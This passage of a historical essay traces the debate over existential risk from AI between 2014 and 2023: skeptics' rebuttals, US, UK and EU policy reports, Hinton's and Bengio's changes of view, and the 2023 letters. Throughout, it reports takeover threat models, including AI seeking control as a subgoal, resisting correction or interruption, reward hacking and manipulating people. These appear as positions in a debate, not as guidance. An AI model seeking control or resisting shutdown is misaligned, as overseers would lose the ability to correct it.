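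The warnings may still have done damage. Funding had been rising sharply since about 2012, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, but it might have risen faster if Musk and Hawking had kept quiet, and some students may have chosen another subject. But a claim of such a loss needs evidence, and ITIF offered only a prediction.

Judging by earlier slumps in funding, AI has lost more money to enthusiasts' overpromising than to alarm. In the early 1960s, many Americans feared "cybernation", or automation by computers, and a committee petitioned President Johnson about it in 1964. Technology's Stories recounts that these fears were already fading when ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to cut AI funding around 1970. The agency made the cuts because AI's pioneers had not delivered the thinking machines they had promised. Lanier blamed later slumps on the same cycle of overpromising and disappointment.

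Even if the warnings were proven to have reduced investment, they could still be true. The loss would have to be weighed against whatever danger they helped to prevent, and Atkinson could treat it as decisive only because he was sure the danger was remote. Russell and Tegmark thought that an accident would damage public confidence more than a warning would, and gave the stock market "Flash Crash" as an example.

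### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg

Atkinson (2016) had also warned that frightened policymakers might "ratchet back the pace of progress". In July 2017 Musk asked policymakers for something close to that, telling the National Governors Association that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before anything went wrong. He said that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people", and that by then it would be too late.

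Discover magazine published several specialists' responses in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. Oren Etzioni called Musk's concern an obsession and said that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming", but he wanted research on "AI guardians", systems that would check whether other AI systems obeyed human laws and values. Martin Ford, who had written a book about robots and jobs, thought Musk's fears were legitimate but at least 30 to 50 years early, and warned that regulation might let China get ahead.

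Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, called Musk alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating AI at once. He wanted rules for "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed thought machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, and he expected safety researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then. That is reasonable, but it depends on people taking the danger seriously enough to pay for the research, as Musk had done.

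About a week after the speech, someone asked Zuckerberg about Musk's warnings during a live video Q&A. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would save lives by diagnosing diseases and preventing car crashes, so slowing it down would do harm. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". Skeptics had been making the same objection about Musk's expertise since 2014. Musk gave no reason for his view in the reply, while Zuckerberg gave one that did not address how likely AI is to escape control.

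### Is doubt about AI like doubt about tobacco?

Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in reassuring people. Seth Baum, who had tried to reconcile the two camps, examined such motives in a 2018 paper, "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool". He distinguished intellectual skepticism, whose goal is understanding, from politicized skepticism, whose goal is something else, such as avoiding regulation.

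His model was the tobacco industry. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts that cigarette executives met in December 1953 to discuss research that threatened their business. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of disputing the findings directly. Other industries later cast doubt on the science of acid rain and global warming in similar ways.

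Baum saw only hints that skeptics of superintelligence were already doing this. They ran no advertising campaigns, and much of the debate took place in scholarly journals in a constructive tone. The hints came from AI researchers who wanted to protect their field from another slump, intellectuals such as Steven Pinker who were making a broader argument about progress, and executives such as Zuckerberg. Baum admitted he had no evidence of Pinker's motives. He also cited a survey of 45 projects to build general AI, only two of which dismissed the risks.

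He worried that if superintelligence became profitable, some of the people best able to judge its risks would work for the companies building it. The evidence would probably remain uncertain, and several of those companies also controlled what the public read online.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the most important point, the evidence. Tobacco executives were casting doubt on studies of actual smokers with cancer. Nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence in 2014 or 2018, so skeptics did not have to manufacture uncertainty. ITIF comes closest to Baum's pattern, since it took money from technology companies and told policymakers not to hold AI back. But its method was nearly the opposite, because the tobacco companies said the science was unsettled, while Atkinson said there should be no debate that dangerous AI was far off.

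Baum noted that companies could also use the warnings politically, by expressing concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives have since done so. A hidden motive on either side is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, but doubts about superintelligence could be correct even if a company had paid for them. Baum, who has a stake of his own as head of an institute that studies catastrophic risks, was careful not to infer that the skeptics were wrong.

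## How did the replies enter government reports?

The skeptics' arguments had reached the White House before Musk spoke to the governors in July 2017. AI researchers took them there by serving on an expert panel, speaking at official workshops and answering a public request for comments. Officials accepted the arguments that dangerous AI was decades away and that government should deal with nearer problems first, but they also recommended research on the long-term danger.

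### Stanford's report of September 2016

The first of these documents came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field about every five years. Eric Horvitz designed the project after the AAAI panel of 2008–09, so it did not begin as an answer to Musk and Hawking, but their warnings may have sped it up. It started in December 2014, the month of Hawking's BBC interview. Its organizers expected to have several years to prepare, but they shortened the schedule when they saw how much public interest AI was attracting.

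*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) considered how AI might change North American cities over the next fifteen years, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. Its 17 authors included Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Ryan Calo, whose law review article answering Musk and Hawking appeared the next year. The group found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to in the near future. They also used versions of the other replies, discussing lost jobs, surveillance and police software that might single out innocent people, and warning that badly informed regulation could stifle innovation.

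gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, gives the first reactions. Etzioni said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". Ronald Arkin, who studies autonomous weapons at Georgia Tech, welcomed a change from "the so-called experts of doom". Stuart Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat. He objected to a conclusion that he thought the panel had implied by dismissing people with long-term concerns, "that there is no long-term risk". Max Tegmark called the panel's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible controversial, and said that some AI researchers found it too pessimistic.

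Russell's objection was fair. A panel that studies city life up to 2030 can reasonably leave out a danger it expects much later, but then its report is not evidence about that danger. The word "imminent" also made the finding easy to accept. Bostrom had never called the danger imminent, and of the three best-known celebrities, only Musk had done so, in a 2014 message he meant to send privately. Digital Trends' headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us*, kept the time limit but again presented the threat as robots that intend to kill people.

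### How researchers took the arguments to Washington

In May 2016 the White House announced a series of workshops on AI. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, describes the first two. Etzioni opened the first by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with general AI later, so people should work on issues such as jobs and privacy. This combined the argument that general AI was too far off to worry about with the argument that present harms deserved attention. In answer to an audience question, he added that people would see more unexpected behavior as software grew more complex. Kate Crawford spoke about holding opaque programs to account, and Pedro Domingos about who controls personal data. Horvitz and Milind Tambe, another of the Stanford authors, spoke at the second workshop.

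Members of the Stanford panel were therefore making their case to officials months before their report came out. The report may have added to their influence. In the preface to its second report, AI100 (2021) credited the first with influencing government advisory boards and workshops in several countries, though it had an interest in judging its own work favorably.

The White House also asked for written comments, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces some of them. MIRI picked comments about safety and the long term, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that researchers were thinking about the celebrities. Writing for the AAAI, Stephen Smith said that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, and complained that "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" had reinforced the idea in the media. Sven Koenig,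 writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, objected to the attention given to "celebrity non-experts". He thought exaggerated hopes and fears were both harmful, because disappointment could cause a backlash against research.

Two groups outside the field were harsher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, said people fear rogue AI because they wrongly believe machines can become sentient. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

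Other respondents wanted the government to pay for work on long-term safety. Bostrom's institute at Oxford listed four topics that it considered ready for research:

- how to supervise a program when people can give it feedback only rarely;
- how to remove its incentive to resist interruption;
- how to stop it from earning rewards in ways its makers did not intend;
- how to infer what people want when they do not behave rationally.

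Ian Goodfellow, a researcher at OpenAI, thought public money could help researchers address such problems early, before anything serious happened.

The skeptics and the worried researchers disagreed more about Bostrom's book than about what to do. In the comment where he dismissed the "false perceptions of threat", Smith also called research on making AI safer urgent. He proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could supervise them. This was more regulation than Etzioni or Atkinson wanted, even though it came from an association whose members Smith said were mostly skeptics.

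### What the White House concluded

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. In it, a committee of federal officials dealt with superintelligence in a few paragraphs, which MIRI quotes at length. Their reasoning was as follows:

1. Existing AI does narrow tasks, and decades of attempts to expand it into general AI have made little headway. Private-sector experts agree that general AI is at least decades away.
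2. Some people predict an intelligence explosion that could leave humans out of control of their destiny or, at worst, extinct. Many researchers expect instead that AI systems will be safe helpers and teammates.
3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified.
4. The best way to prepare for the speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist, while investing in research on longer-term abilities and how to manage them.
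5. Long-term concerns about superintelligent AI therefore "should have little impact on current policy".

The officials added that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence, but that it should not be the main reason for public policy.

The third step makes this a better argument than most versions of the present-harms argument, because the White House committee did not have to estimate the danger. Calo's version worked only if the danger was very small. If the same policies are best however large the danger is, people who disagree about superintelligence can still support them.

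An example from the workshops shows how work on present problems could help later. One team wrote software to control traffic lights and at first forgot to account for pedestrians. Conn pointed out that such an omission could be much more serious in a more powerful system. Leaving something out of a machine's objective is the same kind of mistake, so methods for catching it would be useful to both camps. But the team could correct its traffic lights after noticing the problem, whereas Bostrom feared a system that would prevent people from correcting it. Practice on ordinary software may not teach engineers how to handle such a system.

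The third step also depends on the first. A government that expects general AI in thirty years can train its own experts, fund safety research and fix the software it already uses. Most of that is worthwhile even if superintelligence never arrives. A government that expects general AI in five years might also want to restrict the most powerful systems, which would be a serious mistake if the fears were groundless. The sooner a government expects general AI, the more its best policy depends on whether the fears are justified.

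The officials wrote that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", a stronger claim than their evidence supported. Elsewhere in the report, they cited a survey in which half of the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, only 24 years away. They called these predictions highly uncertain. The figures match those of Müller and Bostrom, whose sample leaned toward believers in general AI. The median respondent in that survey also gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022, a possibility the officials' wording ruled out.

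They did not name any celebrity, but they noted that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the fears. President Barack Obama told Wired that month, in an interview MIRI also quotes, that he and others had talked to "folks like Elon Musk who are concerned about the superintelligent machine". He thought general AI was a reasonably long way off, and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. As a precaution, he saw some sense in benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

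Musk had evidently reached the president, but had persuaded him only that somebody should keep watch. The officials had asked researchers which developments would show that general AI was getting closer, and they reported three kinds of answer. The first was a system that can do a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the housecleaning as well as a person. Nobody has built one. The second was a single method that replaces several specialized ones, and the third was the ability to transfer what a system learns to new applications. These two have largely happened. A single type of neural network now handles text, images and speech, and language models apply what they have learned to tasks nobody trained them for. Both signs appeared within about ten years, too soon to be left to Obama's grandchildren. People still dispute what they imply, which was also the problem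 with Etzioni's list of canaries.

### Britain and the European Parliament

On the same day in October 2016, the Science and Technology Committee of Britain's House of Commons published its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. The members thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field, but they wanted careful scrutiny of its ethical, legal and social effects to begin at once. They were mainly concerned with opaque decisions, biased data, privacy and legal responsibility, and they proposed a standing commission on AI to keep these questions under review. Their priorities were close to the White House's, although they did not make its argument that the same policies would suit either future.

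The European Parliament came closest to repeating the warnings, but it cut most of them from its final text. In a 2016 draft of a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and, if people did not prepare, might threaten their control over their own creation and even the survival of the species. When Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February 2017, it kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Most of the resolution concerns who should pay when a robot causes damage. Its most disputed proposal was that the European Commission consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons".

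A House of Lords committee was more openly skeptical in *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018. It discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were out of step with reality, and that the real risks were more mundane, though still pressing. One of the five principles it proposed for an AI code was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. That principle covers weapons and fraudulent chatbots, and would also cover a machine like Bostrom's.

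In all four documents, politicians and officials gave superintelligence much less attention than present problems. This was not entirely due to the skeptics. Legislators deal more with liability and privacy than with machines that do not exist, and they might have written much the same reports if nobody had argued with Musk. The European draft resolution is the best sign that the outcome was not automatic, because someone took out a reference to the survival of the species that someone else had put in.

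### Did famous outsiders crowd out the experts?

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, a social scientist now at the University of Stirling, followed the warnings of 2014 to 2018 through the press and into policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. He called the people who issued the warnings "expanding experts" because they had undoubted expertise in one field but spoke about another, in which their knowledge was questionable. He argued that their statements influenced the documents and that AI experts were largely absent from the debates, and he recommended bringing those experts into policymaking.

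The claim about impact is right in the sense that the famous speakers helped put the subject on the agenda. The White House officials mentioned the pronouncements of industry leaders, Obama mentioned Musk, and Delvaux's draft contained a fear very like Hawking's. The warnings had to be answered, but each of the final texts gave them little weight. If Musk had shaped the conclusions of the White House report, they would have been much closer to what he asked of the governors nine months later.

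Experts took part in the American discussions, contrary to the claim that they were absent. Most of the 17 Stanford authors were computer scientists or roboticists, and the panel also included an economist and a law professor. AI researchers spoke at the White House workshops, and two of their professional societies sent comments. The officials explicitly based their view of general AI on the consensus of experts. The House of Lords committee also heard from computer scientists, including Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. The claim may be truer of newspapers, where reporters often quoted Hawking or Musk without asking anyone in the field.

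The United States had nearly the opposite problem, because the same few experts appeared repeatedly. In 2016 Etzioni helped write the Stanford report, opened the first White House workshop and surveyed the AAAI's Fellows about superintelligence. The AAAI sent out that survey for him and later told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptics. The survey, the Stanford report, the AAAI's comment and the White House's expert consensus came partly from the same people, so they are not four separate confirmations. Russell, who could have argued the other side, was not on the Stanford panel.

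Galanos's later work blurs the distinction between experts and outsiders. His doctoral thesis, *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence* (2023), drew on 25 interviews with AI specialists in Britain and on documents from earlier periods of excitement about AI. He concluded that hype overwhelmingly influences the culture of AI research and that researchers contribute to the hype. If so, putting more AI researchers on a panel adds technical knowledge but does not guarantee a detached view of the field's prospects.

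### Stanford's reports of 2021 and 2026

The Stanford project is a rare record of how expert panels' assessments of AI changed. Its second and third panels answered the same standing questions, including one about the most pressing dangers of AI. The first panel reported in 2016, before these questions existed, so comparisons with its report are less exact.

Michael Littman, who had made the airbag comparison in 2015, chaired the second panel. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021), critics had found the first report too narrow, and about half of the new panel had expertise in social issues. Progressive Charlestown's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), a reprint of the news release, lists algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception among the risks that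 had become urgent. The panel also worried about people who treat technology as a cure for social problems, and about statistical judgments in criminal justice.

Crawford and Calo had written about these harms roughly five years earlier. The panel no longer began by reassuring readers that AI would not destroy them, but the main dangers it described still came from people using existing systems badly.

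The third panel published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) lists Wooldridge as chair of the 12 members, who included Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh. Norvig had challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion in his answer to Edge, and Walsh had called Musk alarmist in 2017. Smith (2026) lists the panel's twelve main findings in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. One is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The panel also described cybersecurity as a major area of risk and military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts.

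This is a large change from 2016, and with Norvig and Walsh on the panel, it can't be explained by the selection of alarmists. But the finding is not a prediction of extinction, and risks that have begun to emerge may still prove manageable. The panel was also skeptical in other ways. It thought the method behind recent progress, training on ever more data with ever more computing power, was running into limits, and it wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way."

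Some of the first panel's forecasts now look too optimistic, and others too cautious. It expected automated trucks, flying vehicles and personal robots to be commonplace by 2030, at least in certain niches, but robots are still far from common in homes. The third panel found that AI was transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed were beyond its reach. It wrote that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026, and it expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued. The White House's advice in 2016 had relied on experts being able to say that general AI was at least decades away.

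## What happened to the replies when AI researchers gave the warnings in 2023?

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected experts, stopped believing that human-level AI was decades away. They said that machines smarter than people might come within years and might escape human control. Skeptics could no longer answer that only outsiders were worried, so they said more about the harm AI was already doing and about the motives of companies that both built AI and warned about it.

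### The letters of March and May

The first big warning of the year still looked like those of 2015. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

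Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on AI development. Wozniak had also signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. Few people from the leading laboratories signed, and no laboratory paused. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Musk's foundation was the largest listed donor in 2021 to the institute that organized the letter, giving about $4.2 million. Pranksters embarrassed the organizers by signing as Yann LeCun and as Chinese president Xi Jinping.

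The second warning was a single sentence of 22 words, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, because a list of 30 proposals "dilutes the message".

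The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence, and its brevity let people with quite different views sign. Peter Norvig signed it although he had challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2015, which the statement does not mention. Of the three best-known celebrities, only Bill Gates signed. Stephen Hawking had died in 2018.

| Person | 2014 to 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
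| Musk | Called AI probably the biggest existential threat | Signed the pause letter |
| Gates | Was "concerned about super intelligence" | Signed the extinction statement |
| Bengio | Said "fear-mongering" might drive away investors and students | Signed both |
| Norvig | Doubted that more thinking solves every problem | Signed the extinction statement |
| LeCun | Thought the public overestimated the danger | Signed neither, and accused company heads of lobbying for self-serving rules |
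| Andrew Ng | Compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars | Said big companies were spreading fear to hold back competitors |

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton was already pessimistic about AI in 2015. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that he told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London that year that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was "in the camp that is hopeless." He thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." He also doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. He said less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, although a baby can control its mother.

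In other interviews he sounded more like the skeptics. In *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (Maclean's, March 2016), he compared AI to a backhoe, a digging machine that can knock someone's head off, though nobody would refuse to build one for that reason. He wanted people to improve their politics instead of crippling the technology. In *Four Questions For* (Gigaom, 2017), he said he was "not too worried about the popular fantasy" of evil robots taking over. He worried much more about what someone like Hitler or Mussolini could do with an army of intelligent robots.

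The biggest change in 2023 was in Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of when AI would become smarter than people. He had believed that such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he said in an interview quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), but now he thought it was very close. "I have suddenly switched my views," Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying.

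Hinton's 2016 interview with Maclean's helps to explain the switch. He believed then that human-level abilities would require a network with as many adjustable connections as the brain, which has about 1,000 trillion. The largest networks had about a billion, a million times fewer, and would have needed 20 years to catch up even if they had doubled in size every year. But the new chatbots began to show common sense long before they reached that size. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) reports his view that the chatbots have far fewer connections than a person yet know about a thousand times as much. He concluded that they might be learning by a better method than the brain's.

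Hinton's other reason was that digital minds can share what they learn. A company can run many identical copies of a model, let each learn from different data, and copy the changes to all the others, whereas people have to explain things to one another. Bengio, who found this argument persuasive, cited an estimate that speech carries 39 bits of information per second. At that rate, a person would need about 13 years to read out the billion connection strengths of a 2016 network, at 16 bits each, while computers can copy them in seconds.

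Hinton feared much the same thing Bostrom had described. He expected someone to let machines set their own subgoals, and thought they would soon find "getting more control" a very good one, since control is useful for almost any other goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Hinton's expertise gave the argument a bigger audience, but its main steps were the same as in 2014.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

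Bengio's earlier views were closer to the typical skeptic's. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (January 2016), Knight asked him whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", as Musk had put it. Bengio replied that nobody had suddenly found "some magical recipe". He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, from millions of examples and in specialized ways. He joked that the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences, but he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

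A year later, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California. Bengio told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference and that the discussions had left "a strong impression", but he thought the participants had said too little about people misusing AI.

Bengio described his change of mind in unusual detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. He wrote that he had accepted the same arguments for dismissing the danger as most of his colleagues. They thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and would probably work differently from existing systems, which made safeguards seem hard to design. They also expected society to enjoy large benefits long before human-level AI arrived. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart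 Russell's *Human Compatible* and followed its reasoning, but he went on feeling good about his own work.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had spent more than two years trying to make neural networks reason deliberately, which he regarded as the main ability they lacked. If they were now close to having it, human-level AI would arrive sooner than he had expected. He now gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

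Neither man credited the celebrities. Bengio heard Musk's warning in 2016 and rejected it, then changed his mind seven years later because of chatbots. But people close to the celebrities did influence him. Tegmark's institute organized the Asilomar conference, and Russell had co-written Hawking's first article. This account relies on the two men's own recollections. Rodney Brooks would object that they had mistaken fluent performance for competence, and Bengio warned that bias probably affected his thinking. Still, AI's progress since then has made "decades to centuries" look much too slow.

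### What remained of the expertise objection?

The expertise objection depends on the claim that people who work in AI are not worried. After May 2023 nobody could say this of Hinton and Bengio, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. But LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with them, thought they were wrong. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally mistaken about the danger.

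Bengio suggested why careful experts might disagree so strongly. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard both wanted to be conservative about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who gave it a 10 percent chance, thought this meant playing down the possibility. Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Fermi's caution is right for a scientist deciding what to claim, but a government deciding what to prepare for should follow Szilard's.

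Some critics questioned the newly worried researchers rather than their arguments. In June 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru asked why anyone should trust people who had praised AI's potential and then warned of its dangers. Some people who had given earlier warnings seemed "a little miffed" by the attention Hinton was getting for changing his mind late, according to *Canadian artificial intelligence leader Geoffrey Hinton piles on fears of computer takeover*. A late change of mind is a poor reason to distrust someone who can point to the evidence that caused it, as Bengio could.

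The older form of the objection also survived. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, wrote that science fiction had fed "mass hysteria" and cited the pause letter as evidence. They said a lack of education about AI was one of the greatest causes of the fear. That may be true of many people who were frightened by films, but it cannot explain Hinton's fear. They also cited forecasts that AI would cause human extinction, which averaged 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records and 3 percent among AI experts. They concluded that the threat was low, but a 3 percent chance of human extinction is not low.

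### The authors of *Stochastic Parrots*

The skeptics who answered the pause letter most effectively could do so without denying Hinton's expertise. In 2021 Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to programs that string words together by probability, without understanding them. The paper argued that ever larger language models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text, and produced fluent sentences that readers would mistake for the work of a mind. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, according to articles listed in the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots*. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

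In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute cited this paper in the same footnote as Bostrom's book. The four women replied in a joint statement on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify machine-made images and text, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. Bengio, who signed the letter, had himself used the word "fear-mongering" in 2015.

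They also objected to the institute's philosophy. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023), a social media post, quotes them calling the institute a "longtermist organization". Longtermists think improving the distant future is one of the most important moral aims, and the four associated this view with hopes of enhanced humans colonizing space. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they trace AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and ask for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor.

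The critics were replying to Musk's letter, but their argument came from research on biased software and the workers behind it. They were also better organized than in 2016, when Kate Crawford made her case in a newspaper. By 2023 they had their own institutes and conferences, and their supporters included Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch.

An editorial in Nature that June added two claims, which Swoboda and colleagues summarize. One was that talk of doomsday drives nations to race for AI, which encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. The other was that it lets a small group of technologists and executives dominate the debate and leaves out other people with relevant knowledge. The claim about a race is plausible, because a government that hears AI described as overwhelmingly powerful may decide to build it first. The claim about weaker regulation does not fit the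 pause letter well, because its signatories asked for new regulators, independent audits and legal liability for harm. These measures would also help people whom biased programs treat unfairly. Later experiments also did not find that headlines about extinction consistently made people care less about present harms.

Many of those who warned also acknowledged present harms. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists discrimination and the concentration of power among the problems he had already discussed. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, published a joint letter proposing US policies against both current and future harms. But the four women could still fairly complain about which part of the pause letter made the news.

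### Could people just turn it off?

Some skeptics continued to dispute the danger itself. LeCun said in October 2023 that the debate was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. A researcher had made a similar argument about a mouse eight years earlier.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a different reply, that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Steven Pinker had given the shortest version, that nobody should build a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer. Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a longer one in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply electricity and make chips, so it would want to keep them alive, at least until the whole economy was automated. People could reconsider at each step toward full automation.

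A superintelligence "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", Hinton replied, "but after that, maybe not." He added that a machine able to manipulate people would not have to pull any levers itself. Swoboda and colleagues therefore put more trust in decisions people make before a superintelligence exists, and noted that a pause in development is one such decision. So Pinker's advice not to build the machine was closer to the pause letter's proposal than it sounded.

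Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also suggested in 2016 that people would notice if computers were exterminating them and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from people using AI maliciously, and an off switch is not much help if someone powerful wants the machine to stay on.

### Were the companies warning to help themselves?

From 2014 to 2017, critics had accused worried people of believing a myth. The company heads who signed the May 2023 statement invited a simpler suspicion, that they had something to gain. Warning that a product might end the world also makes it sound powerful. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told a US Senate committee that AI needed regulation. Roose reported that Altman favored government licenses for the makers of the most advanced models.

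In an October 2023 interview with the Australian Financial Review, Andrew Ng accused some large technology companies of creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for licenses that would crush innovation. His argument combined Robert Atkinson's earlier one about innovation with a charge of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

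LeCun was more specific, accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei that same month of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He told Tegmark that if campaigns like his succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which LeCun considered the real catastrophe.

A license can favor big companies even if nobody intends it to. Suppose meeting the conditions costs $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue, while a startup with $10 million could not afford to apply. OpenAI's leaders had tried to answer this objection in May by proposing to exempt companies and open-source projects whose models fell below a high threshold of ability. The exemption would protect most startups, but not a competitor that wanted to give away a model as capable as OpenAI's.

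Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which hardly fitted a conspiracy of big technology companies. His departure is weaker evidence than that reply suggests, because he later said in Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his exit to speak freely. Still, he no longer had a Google salary to protect, and Bengio and Russell were university professors.

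The executives' motives are harder to judge, but some of them had expressed the fear before they had AI products to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he probably did not invent the danger to promote ChatGPT. The rules he later proposed could still have been bad ones, because a sincere person can also prefer rules that suit their company.

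Swoboda and colleagues doubted that warning the public was a sensible way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation. They also cited a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is true, the company was discouraging talk of danger, though it could have had reasons to discuss extinction in general terms while hiding particular faults.

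Skeptics had interests as well. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its language models and whose leaders had not signed the statement in May. Ng ran a fund that started AI companies. Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, also argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about its future abilities were speculative. Gebru had described warnings of extinction as a diversion by people who invest in AI, but attention to present harms can also suit an AI company facing new rules on its most powerful models.

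### Bletchley Park

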